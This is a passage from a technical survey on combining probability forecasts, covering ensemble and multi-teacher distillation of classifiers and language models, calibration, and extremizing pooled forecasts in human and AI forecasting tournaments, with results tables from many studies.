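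There are two main ways to preserve the teachers' disagreement in the student. *Hydra* (Tran, Veeling and colleagues, 2020) gives the student one output layer per teacher on top of a shared network. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (Malinin, 2019) trains the student to output a distribution over probabilities, which for two classes can be a beta distribution. If two teachers give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the beta distribution with the same mean and spread has parameters of about 5.5 and 1.8. If they give 0.77 and 0.73, the parameters are about 351 and 117. Both distributions have a mean of 0.75, but the second is far narrower. On three image datasets, Malinin found that a student trained this way approached the ensemble's classification performance and was better than an ordinarily distilled student at detecting its own mistakes and unfamiliar inputs.

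The method needs teachers that disagree. *Self-Distribution Distillation* (2022) points out that many image networks reach almost perfect accuracy on their training data and are severely overconfident, which leaves little diversity for the student to capture.

Memorisation can also prevent a student from inheriting the ensemble's calibration. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Ensemble Distillation With Weight Averaging and Diversifying Perturbation*, distilled four networks with the same loss into one. These are their results for ResNet-18 networks on Tiny ImageNet:

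| Model | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, no distillation | 64.8% | 10.4 | 3.1 | 1.58 |
| Ensemble of four | 69.3% | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.27 |
| Ordinary student | 68.9% | 9.9 | 4.4 | 1.39 |
| Student of a distribution over probabilities | 62.4% | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.57 |
| Nam and colleagues' student | 69.1% | 8.5 | 3.8 | 1.34 |

The ordinary student is almost as accurate as the ensemble but much less well calibrated. On the training images, the teachers' predictions are nearly identical and assign probabilities close to 1, so the student is never trained on the less confident predictions they would make on new images. Reich and colleagues probably got a different result with translation models because those models were far from memorising their much larger training set. The student in the fourth row has the lowest ECE but is less accurate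 than a single network trained without distillation.

Nam and colleagues address the problem by altering the training images. During training, their student has several subnetworks, each imitating one teacher. They search for small changes to an image that make the teachers disagree while the subnetworks still agree, and train the student on the changed image. They then average the subnetworks' weights, so the finished student is as fast as a single network. An earlier version, *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles* (2021), used only the teachers' disagreement to choose the changes and beat Malinin's approach on CIFAR-10 in both accuracy and uncertainty estimates.

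The newer method helped most on CIFAR-100, where its student had an ECE of 6.7 and an NLL of 0.79, compared with 13.0 and 1.04 for an ordinary student. The ensemble's NLL was 0.71. When Nam and colleagues added noise, blur and other corruptions to the test images, the ECE was 11.4 for the ensemble, 20.8 for their student and 34.1 for the ordinary student.

Teachers trained with different losses would disagree even on memorised images, but the disagreement would not be useful. On CIFAR-100, a cross-entropy teacher gives the right class a probability of nearly 1, and a teacher trained with label smoothing of 0.1 gives it about 0.90. Their linear pool gives it about 0.95 for every training image, easy or hard, so distilling them is much like training the student with label smoothing of 0.05. This is an inference from the losses, since the teachers in these experiments were all trained with the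 same loss.

### Learning from samples of the pool

A student can also learn the linear pool from samples, without using the teachers' probabilities. If each training example is sampled from a randomly chosen teacher, the average cross-entropy on the examples is the cross-entropy against the linear pool.

Ettinger, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Motion Forecasting Models with Ensemble Distillation*, used this approach at the self-driving car company Waymo. Their models predict several possible paths for each nearby road user, with a probability for each. If one model predicts a left turn and another a right turn, averaging the paths would predict driving straight on, so the pool keeps both paths and adds up the probabilities. They distilled 20 such models, all with the same architecture and loss:

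| Model | Mean average precision | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 0.412 | 1 |
| Ensemble of 20 | 0.446 | 20 |
| Student | 0.438 | 1.36 |

The student kept about three quarters of the ensemble's gain. Ettinger and colleagues don't report calibration error, and their use of temperature is a reason to check it. They softened the teachers' path probabilities with a temperature of 8, which worked best in their tests, but their equations don't include a matching temperature for the student. At a temperature of 8, two paths with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.57 and 0.43. The student's probabilities will be much too flat unless the part of the loss that uses real paths corrects this.

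### Several language models into one

With language models, the choice of loss usually goes together with the choice of which model writes the training text. In ordinary distillation, the student trains on the teachers' responses. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the responses and the teachers score each token, usually with reverse KL. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that this method is used because a student that makes an error halfway through a solution needs guidance on how to continue from that error, which a teacher's own solution doesn't provide.

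Di, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* that, with several teachers, forward KL on the teachers' responses gives the linear pool of whole texts, while reverse KL on the student's responses gives the logarithmic pool of whole texts.

Forward KL therefore avoids the fixed weights of token-by-token averaging. In the earlier example with the physicist and author prompts, nine in ten sampled texts that begin with "a physicist" come from the physicist prompt, so a student trained on them learns the right weights without any special step.

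Di and colleagues illustrate the differences between linear and logarithmic pools with an expert teacher whose weight is 0.9 and a second teacher whose weight is 0.1. In their first case, there are ten possible responses, one of them correct. The expert gives the correct response a probability of 0.99, and the second teacher gives each response 0.1. The linear pool gives the correct response 0.90, and the logarithmic pool gives it 0.98. The logarithmic pool gives the correct response more probability than the linear pool does whenever the expert gives it more than about 0.76. This may help explain why on-policy distillation makes models forget less.

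If the second teacher is misleading instead, the logarithmic pool can fail. When that teacher gives the correct response a probability of 10^(−12), the response's probability under the logarithmic pool is 0.80, and at 10^(−20) it falls to 0.38. Under the linear pool, it is never less than 0.89. Teacher probabilities this small would be unreasonable for an X-ray but are common for responses hundreds of tokens long.

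A logarithmic pool of whole texts can also favour the wrong first token when responses are long. Suppose the expert gives the correct first token a probability of 0.99 and is then nearly certain of each later token, but gives every continuation of the wrong first token equal probability. The second teacher always gives every token equal probability. The pool adds up the probabilities of each first token's continuations, and the wrong first token has many of moderate probability. The pool gives the correct first token 0.98 for a response of one token and 0.85 for one of 40, and from 68 tokens onwards it gives the wrong one a higher probability.

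This last failure may not occur in practice. As Zucchet and Linderman note, training usually ignores how a token affects the later text the student writes. A student that minimises reverse KL separately at each position learns the token-by-token logarithmic pool, which gives the correct first token a probability of 0.98 at any length. However, token-by-token pooling approximated whole-text pooling poorly in Chan and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment.

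### Specialists with different training rewards

Developers now use on-policy distillation to merge specialist models, and *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) lists DeepSeek and NVIDIA among the users. These specialists come closest to teachers trained under different losses, because each had its own reward in reinforcement learning. But most of these projects don't pool the specialists' probabilities. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists, in areas from mathematics to safety, and each prompt went to exactly one of them. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes merging an agentic expert and an alignment expert, again with one teacher per response. A routing policy set the probability of drawing each teacher. If the policy gives both experts a chance on the same prompt, minimizing the student's average loss on that prompt leads to the experts' logarithmic pool.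 *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proposes a method in which all the teachers guide the student on every response.

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Distill What You Trust*, compared pooling with routing. Their three teachers started from the same 3-billion-parameter model and then specialised in mathematics, code or following instructions. The student also started from that model, and its loss was a weighted sum of reverse KLs at each token, so its target was a weighted logarithmic pool. The table gives scores averaged over five training runs:

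| Model | Maths | Code | Instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.0 | 16.0 | 41.7 | 24.9 |
| The right specialist for each task | 22.5 | 21.3 | 47.7 | 30.5 |
| Student, equal weights | 20.1 | 18.7 | 45.0 | 28.0 |
| Student, weights set at each token | 21.9 | 20.7 | 47.6 | 30.0 |
| Student, one teacher chosen by task label | 22.6 | 20.5 | 47.5 | 30.2 |

Equal weights closed only 54% of the gap between the starting model and the specialists, probably because averaging shrinks a change that only one teacher has made. If the mathematics teacher has raised a token's log-odds by 3 and the other two have left it unchanged, the equally weighted logarithmic pool raises it by only 1.

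Sun and colleagues' method gives more weight to the teacher whose probabilities have moved furthest from the starting model's, relative to how far that teacher usually moves. The method closed 91.5% of the gap without task labels. When most of the training prompts combined two skills, it closed 98%, compared with 54.5% for the best alternative that didn't use labels.

The theory of extremizing suggests another remedy, which Sun and colleagues did not test. The starting model serves as the base rate, which every teacher's forecast already includes. Extremizing the equally weighted pool away from the starting model by a factor of 3 would restore the mathematics teacher's full change. It would also triple any change that all three teachers share, so it would suit only specialists that have learned different things.

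The size of the teachers matters too. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) reports results for a 1.7-billion-parameter student on a set of agent tasks. With teachers of the same size, four methods all recovered 96% to 98% of the specialists' performance on their own tasks. With 8-billion-parameter teachers, the methods differed widely:

| Method | Recovered on the specialists' tasks | Points lost on other tasks |
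|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the teachers' responses | 99.3% | 14.8 |
| Distillation with the teachers' probabilities | 93.0% | 11.7 |
| On-policy distillation | 73.3% | 3.3 |

The methods that recovered most also damaged the student's other abilities most.

All of these comparisons between language models use task scores rather than calibration, and a sharper distribution can raise the scores without improving the probabilities. *DemoPSD* (2026) trains the student towards a geometric mixture of a teacher and the student because the mixture is sharper than an average, which spreads probability over both models' most probable tokens. That makes sense for generating text, but a developer who wanted to use the student's probabilities as forecasts would still have to check them against outcomes and probably fit a temperature.

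## Forecasts scored against real events

In a forecasting tournament, people or AI systems give probabilities for events that haven't happened yet, such as whether a leader will leave office by a certain date, and the organisers score the forecasts once the date has passed. This evidence has two advantages over experiments with classifiers. Forecasters can't have memorised the answers if they really made their forecasts before the events, and they often have partly different information, which is the main justification for extremizing.

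These results provide very little evidence about mixing losses, though. Human forecasters have no training loss, and AI companies rarely publish the full mix of losses and rewards behind their models. Many of the AI pools below also combine repeated runs of a single model. The results are therefore about how to pool forecasts and correct the pooled forecast, whatever made the members differ.

### Tournaments with human forecasters

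Two studies from 2014 made extremizing popular. One of them, *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* by Satopää, Baron and colleagues, used forecasts by more than 1,300 experts on 69 geopolitical events. Its rule averages the experts' log-odds and multiplies the average by one fitted factor, and it beat several widely used pooling methods.

Baron and colleagues used the first year of a larger study, funded by the US intelligence community, in which 1,973 people forecast international events. For 80 yes/no questions, they split the forecasters on each question into a more expert and a less expert half, according to how the forecasters rated themselves. They then looked for the factor that gave each pool the lowest Brier score:

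| Forecasters | Pool | Best factor | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More expert | Mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| More expert | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Less expert | Mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

These are large corrections. A factor of 2.43 turns a mean of 0.70 into 0.89, and a factor of 3.08 turns it into 0.93. The less expert half did worse than the experts before the correction and better after it.

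Baron and colleagues explain the pattern with two effects. The first is that random errors near the ends of the probability scale pull the mean, but not the median, towards one half. If the right forecast is 0.99, for example, an error can raise it by at most 0.01 but can lower it by much more. The second is that forecasters who know they are missing information make less extreme forecasts, which affects the mean and the median alike. The median's factor therefore measures only the second effect. A factor of 1.78 implies that the experts' log-odds were about 56% of what the group's combined information justified, and 2.34 implies 43% for the others.

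Baron and colleagues report that extremizing each forecast before averaging works less well than extremizing the average, probably because extremizing first also exaggerates the forecasts on the wrong side of 0.5.

These scores somewhat overstate the benefit of extremizing. Baron and colleagues chose the factors on the same questions that they used for scoring. They also left out a question that they considered misleading, on which the mean forecast was on the wrong side of one half, so extremizing would have made it worse. The factors barely changed when they dropped any one of the remaining questions, so there is little doubt that the data from that year needed some correction.

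Later work on similar tournaments supports going beyond a plain average. Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2014), in *Probability aggregation in time-series*, modelled how more than 2,300 experts changed their forecasts of 166 events over time. The model's pooled forecasts were sharp and well calibrated, even on data not used to fit it. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, found that simple averaging improved geopolitical forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, and Bayesian pooling rules also reduced bias and extracted more of the forecasters' information.

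### A factor chosen in advance

One way to avoid choosing the factor in hindsight is to derive it from theory, as Neyman and Roughgarden did in a separate paper on combining numerical estimates. They assume that an adversary decides what each expert knows, provided that each additional expert adds less new information than the last. The factor with the best worst-case result approaches √3, or about 1.73, as the number of experts grows.

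Sevilla (2021), in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, applied this factor to log-odds and tested it on 899 resolved yes/no questions from Metaculus, a website where volunteers post forecasts. All the pools in this table give recent forecasts more weight:

| Pool | Brier score | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Mean of log-odds | 0.116 | 0.370 |
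| Mean of probabilities, best factor in hindsight (1.60) | 0.112 | 0.355 |
| Mean of log-odds, best factor in hindsight (1.55) | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| Mean of log-odds, theoretical factor, away from one half | 0.111 | 0.351 |
| Mean of log-odds, theoretical factor, away from the base rate | 0.106 | 0.340 |

Averaging log-odds beat averaging probabilities, and extremizing improved both. The theoretical extremizing factor did as well as the one fitted in hindsight. Weighting by recency helped more than extremizing. Without recency weighting, the mean of log-odds had a Brier score of 0.130, and extremizing lowered it only to 0.126.

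The last row measures distance from the base rate, since only 36% of the questions resolved as "yes". As in the Phoenix example, a pooled forecast between the base rate and one half then moves up instead of down. Sevilla notes that this involves some cheating, because he calculated the base rate from the questions he was scoring. He also found signs that the rate was fairly stable over time, in which case past questions would have given a similar number.

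Neyman had reservations about using his result this way. The theorem is about squared error on numerical estimates, not log-odds, and he thought the factor should ultimately come from data. He also suspected that a pool needs less extremizing when its members' forecasts vary less, because the members probably share more information. This agrees with the earlier slope formula, in which the correction grows with the members' disagreement.

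### Ten runs of one AI forecaster

The investment firm Bridgewater built a system that combines most of these ideas. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe its steps:

1. Ten copies of a language model, usually OpenAI's o3, separately search the news and give a probability.
2. A supervisor model reads their reasoning, looks for disagreements and runs further searches to settle them. Its forecast replaces the average of the ten only if it has high confidence in the change.
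3. The system multiplies the log-odds of the result by √3.

The table gives Brier scores on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI forecasts with those of the public and of *superforecasters*, people with exceptional forecasting records.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run | 0.1182 |
| Mean of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| Median of ten runs | 0.1138 |
| Mean of log-odds, × √3 | 0.1085 |
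| Mean of ten runs, log-odds × √3 | 0.1076 |
| Median superforecaster | 0.1110 |

Extremizing improved the score more than averaging did, and whether the system first averaged probabilities or log-odds made little difference. The whole system, with the supervisor, also scored 0.1076, so the published figures don't show what the supervisor adds after extremizing. Before extremizing, the supervisor improved the score to 0.1125. A simpler supervisor that only read the ten forecasts and chose its own number scored 0.1168, worse than the plain average, because it gave too much weight to outliers.

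Alur and colleagues think extremizing is needed because models learn caution from human feedback. In one convincing example, the model's reasoning implied a probability above 99% that a 14-year-old swimming record would survive a short period, but the model answered 97% to allow for the unexpected. Another example is unconvincing, because the model gave a 60% chance to a rise in a bond index that rises in about 61% of months, and the rise that month doesn't make 60% too cautious. Part of the correction may instead be needed because the ten agents run different searches and so have partly different information.

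The best factor in hindsight was 2.27 for the AI system and 1.72 for the superforecasters. Alur and colleagues argue that a fair comparison has to correct both sets of forecasts. Their system still scored better when they applied the superforecasters' best factor to the superforecasters' forecasts, but the gap was not statistically significant even without that correction.

The factor also transferred imperfectly between benchmarks. Platt scaling (here, fitting the factor and a shift on past outcomes) gave 0.1071 when Alur and colleagues fitted it to other questions from the same benchmark. When they fitted it to a different benchmark, it gave 0.1104 and achieved little more than half of the possible gain.

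Pooling an AI system's forecasts with market prices helped on harder questions. On 1,610 questions drawn from a prediction market, the market price had a Brier score of 0.111 and the AI system 0.126. A linear pool with about two thirds of the weight on the market and one third on the AI scored 0.106, better than either. On 76 easier questions, the AI system scored 0.075, the market 0.097, and the pool 0.079, slightly worse than the AI alone.

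Most of these forecasts were about past events, with the system restricted to older news. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of the search results leaked later information, and their checks suggest that the leaks changed the score by less than 1%. In a live test on 64 markets that closed within days, the system scored 0.100 and the market 0.111, but that is too few questions to show which forecasts better.

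### AI forecasts that are too confident

Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, found the opposite bias, overconfidence, when they asked language models for probabilities on 1,614 questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket. All the questions resolved after the models' training data ended. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a similar finding on 300 questions from another market, Kalshi, where most frontier models did worse than always giving the base rate.

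Dai and colleagues correct the forecasts with the *Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator*, a separate language model with about a billion parameters. It reads the question and the first model's forecast, and outputs a mixture of five beta distributions over the event's probability. The mean of the mixture is the corrected forecast. The training loss adds the cross-entropy of that mean on the actual outcome to the KL divergence from the distribution of human forecasts to the mixture. Because the calibrator reads the question, it can correct two forecasts of 0.70 in different directions, which a single factor can't do.

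The table gives Brier scores, with ECE in percentage points in brackets. The last column shows results on 3,208 Kalshi questions that were not used to fit the corrections.

| Forecast | Claude Sonnet 4 | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B on Kalshi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single stated probability | 0.146 (10.4) | 0.158 (11.1) | 0.238 (9.7) |
| Average of several runs | 0.143 (10.0) | 0.143 (9.7) | not reported |
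| Platt scaling | 0.129 (3.4) | 0.142 (7.9) | 0.251 (14.8) |
| Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator | 0.125 (2.7) | 0.133 (4.6) | 0.228 (5.9) |

Averaging runs of one model hardly improved its calibration. Platt scaling did, but on Kalshi it made both the calibration and the Brier score worse than no correction. (Dai and colleagues fit the S-curve to the probability itself instead of its log-odds, so their version is not quite the same as extremizing.)

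The two studies don't really contradict each other. Alur and colleagues' system averaged the forecasts of ten agents that had read the news, and both the news and the averaging reduce overconfidence. Dai and colleagues apparently asked a model for the probabilities of events after its training data ended, without giving it any news. An extremizing factor of √3 would have suited the first set of forecasts and made the second worse.

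Dai and colleagues also tested two models whose training rewards are known. The reward for OpenForecaster-8B combined accuracy with the Brier score, and the reward for Future-as-a-label-32B was cross-entropy.

| Model | Metaculus and Polymarket | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no forecasting training | 0.185 (16.4) | 0.258 (11.6) |
| OpenForecaster-8B, accuracy and Brier | 0.157 (8.4) | 0.244 (9.3) |
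| Qwen3-32B, no forecasting training | 0.158 (11.1) | 0.238 (9.7) |
| Future-as-a-label-32B, cross-entropy | 0.137 (4.6) | 0.258 (15.9) |

Both rewards roughly halved the ECE on the first set of questions. On Kalshi, the model trained with cross-entropy was worse than the model it started from, while the one trained with the Brier score still had a small advantage. The two models also differ in size and training questions, so this isn't a clean test of the rewards. The models would make a natural mixed-loss pair, but Dai and colleagues didn't pool them.

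### Pools of different AI models

*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) comes closer to mixed training, since it pools forecasts from models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 mini, which come from different companies. It counts how often a pair of weaker models matches or beats a benchmark model, and how often it beats both of its own members, across 1,121 pairs:

| Rule | Matched or beat the benchmark | Beat both members |
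|---|---|---|
| Linear, learned | 69% | 63% |
| Log-odds, learned | 26% | 51% |
| Mean of probabilities | 24% | 42% |
| Mean of log-odds | 28% | 42% |

The linear and logarithmic pools were about equally good without fitting, but fitting helped the linear pool far more. This may be because a single confident mistake affects an average of log-odds much more than an average of probabilities. The companies' training losses are unknown, so the result can't be traced to them.

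Shared errors among the members limit every such pool. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) stresses that the gain depends on weakly correlated errors, which isn't the same as a wide spread of answers. It describes an earlier study in which the median forecast of 12 language models was statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from that of a crowd of 925 people. That study had only 31 questions, so it could have missed a sizeable difference.

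Metaculus also runs tournaments for AI forecasting programs ("bots"), where pooling is standard practice. In its survey of autumn 2025 entrants, 86% of prize winners combined several forecasts per question. When Metaculus applied Platt scaling to bots' forecasts from two earlier tournaments, the Brier score improved by 0.016 on yes/no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice ones. Platt scaling can make forecasts more or less extreme, so this gain doesn't show whether the bots were too cautious or too confident.

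About 38% of the winners capped their forecasts at a maximum and minimum, and among the winners, those who capped tended to score higher. This is only a correlation, but there is a clear reason to expect it, because a 99.9% forecast on one misread question can cancel the gains from many good forecasts. Capping is compatible with extremizing, since a bot can push 0.70 up to 0.80 and still cap its forecasts at 0.98.

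The latest results show that a pool's membership matters more than its size. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots finished 0.26 points per question behind ten professional forecasters, a gap that was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). A team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind. In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team had been 20 points behind.

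Other comparisons also suggest that the best AI forecasters have caught up with humans. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced probable parity with skilled humans in July 2026. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts AI at or above the best human level on traditional forecasting questions. These rankings compare whole systems, including their search tools, so they don't help much in choosing between pooling rules.

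### The dispute over extremizing

Not all forecasters accept extremizing. Samotsvety, a team with a strong record, drops the most extreme forecasts and takes the geometric mean of the remaining odds, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). For a yes/no question, that is a logarithmic pool with no extremizing factor.

Extremizing by a factor of √3 raises a pooled forecast from 0.70 to 0.81. Under the Brier score, this improves the forecast only if the events happen more than about 76% of the time, halfway between the two numbers. The expected loss falls by 0.021 if they happen 85% of the time and rises by 0.035 if they happen 60% of the time. Extremizing therefore helps only as long as the pool remains too cautious.

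Critics of Sevilla's result argued that Metaculus forecasters had been underconfident in the site's early years but had since improved, so an extremizing factor fitted to the whole history would correct a fault that was disappearing. One critic repeatedly fitted the factor to the latest 100 questions and applied it to the next ones. Over roughly the last 200 questions, the extremized pool scored almost the same as the median and the plain mean of log-odds. Supporters reply that forecasters' confidence should change slowly, so recent questions are still a reasonable guide to the next few.

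Extremizing also fails when forecasters have seen each other's answers. If nine people copy one person's 0.70, the right forecast is still 0.70, but extremizing gives 0.81. Public forecasting sites and prediction markets allow such copying. Shared evidence also lowers the right factor, as in the loan example from Lichtendahl and colleagues. A shared bias is worse, because a factor above 1 then moves the pool further from the truth. For example, ten language models that learned from the same misleading articles will all give forecasts on the wrong side of one half.

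The tournament factors may also be too large to use in other settings. Baron and colleagues' 2.43 comes from people who read different news and knew they were missing some of it. Applying it to the clinic's linear pool of 0.75 would give 0.94, well past the treatment threshold, even though the two networks saw the same X-ray.
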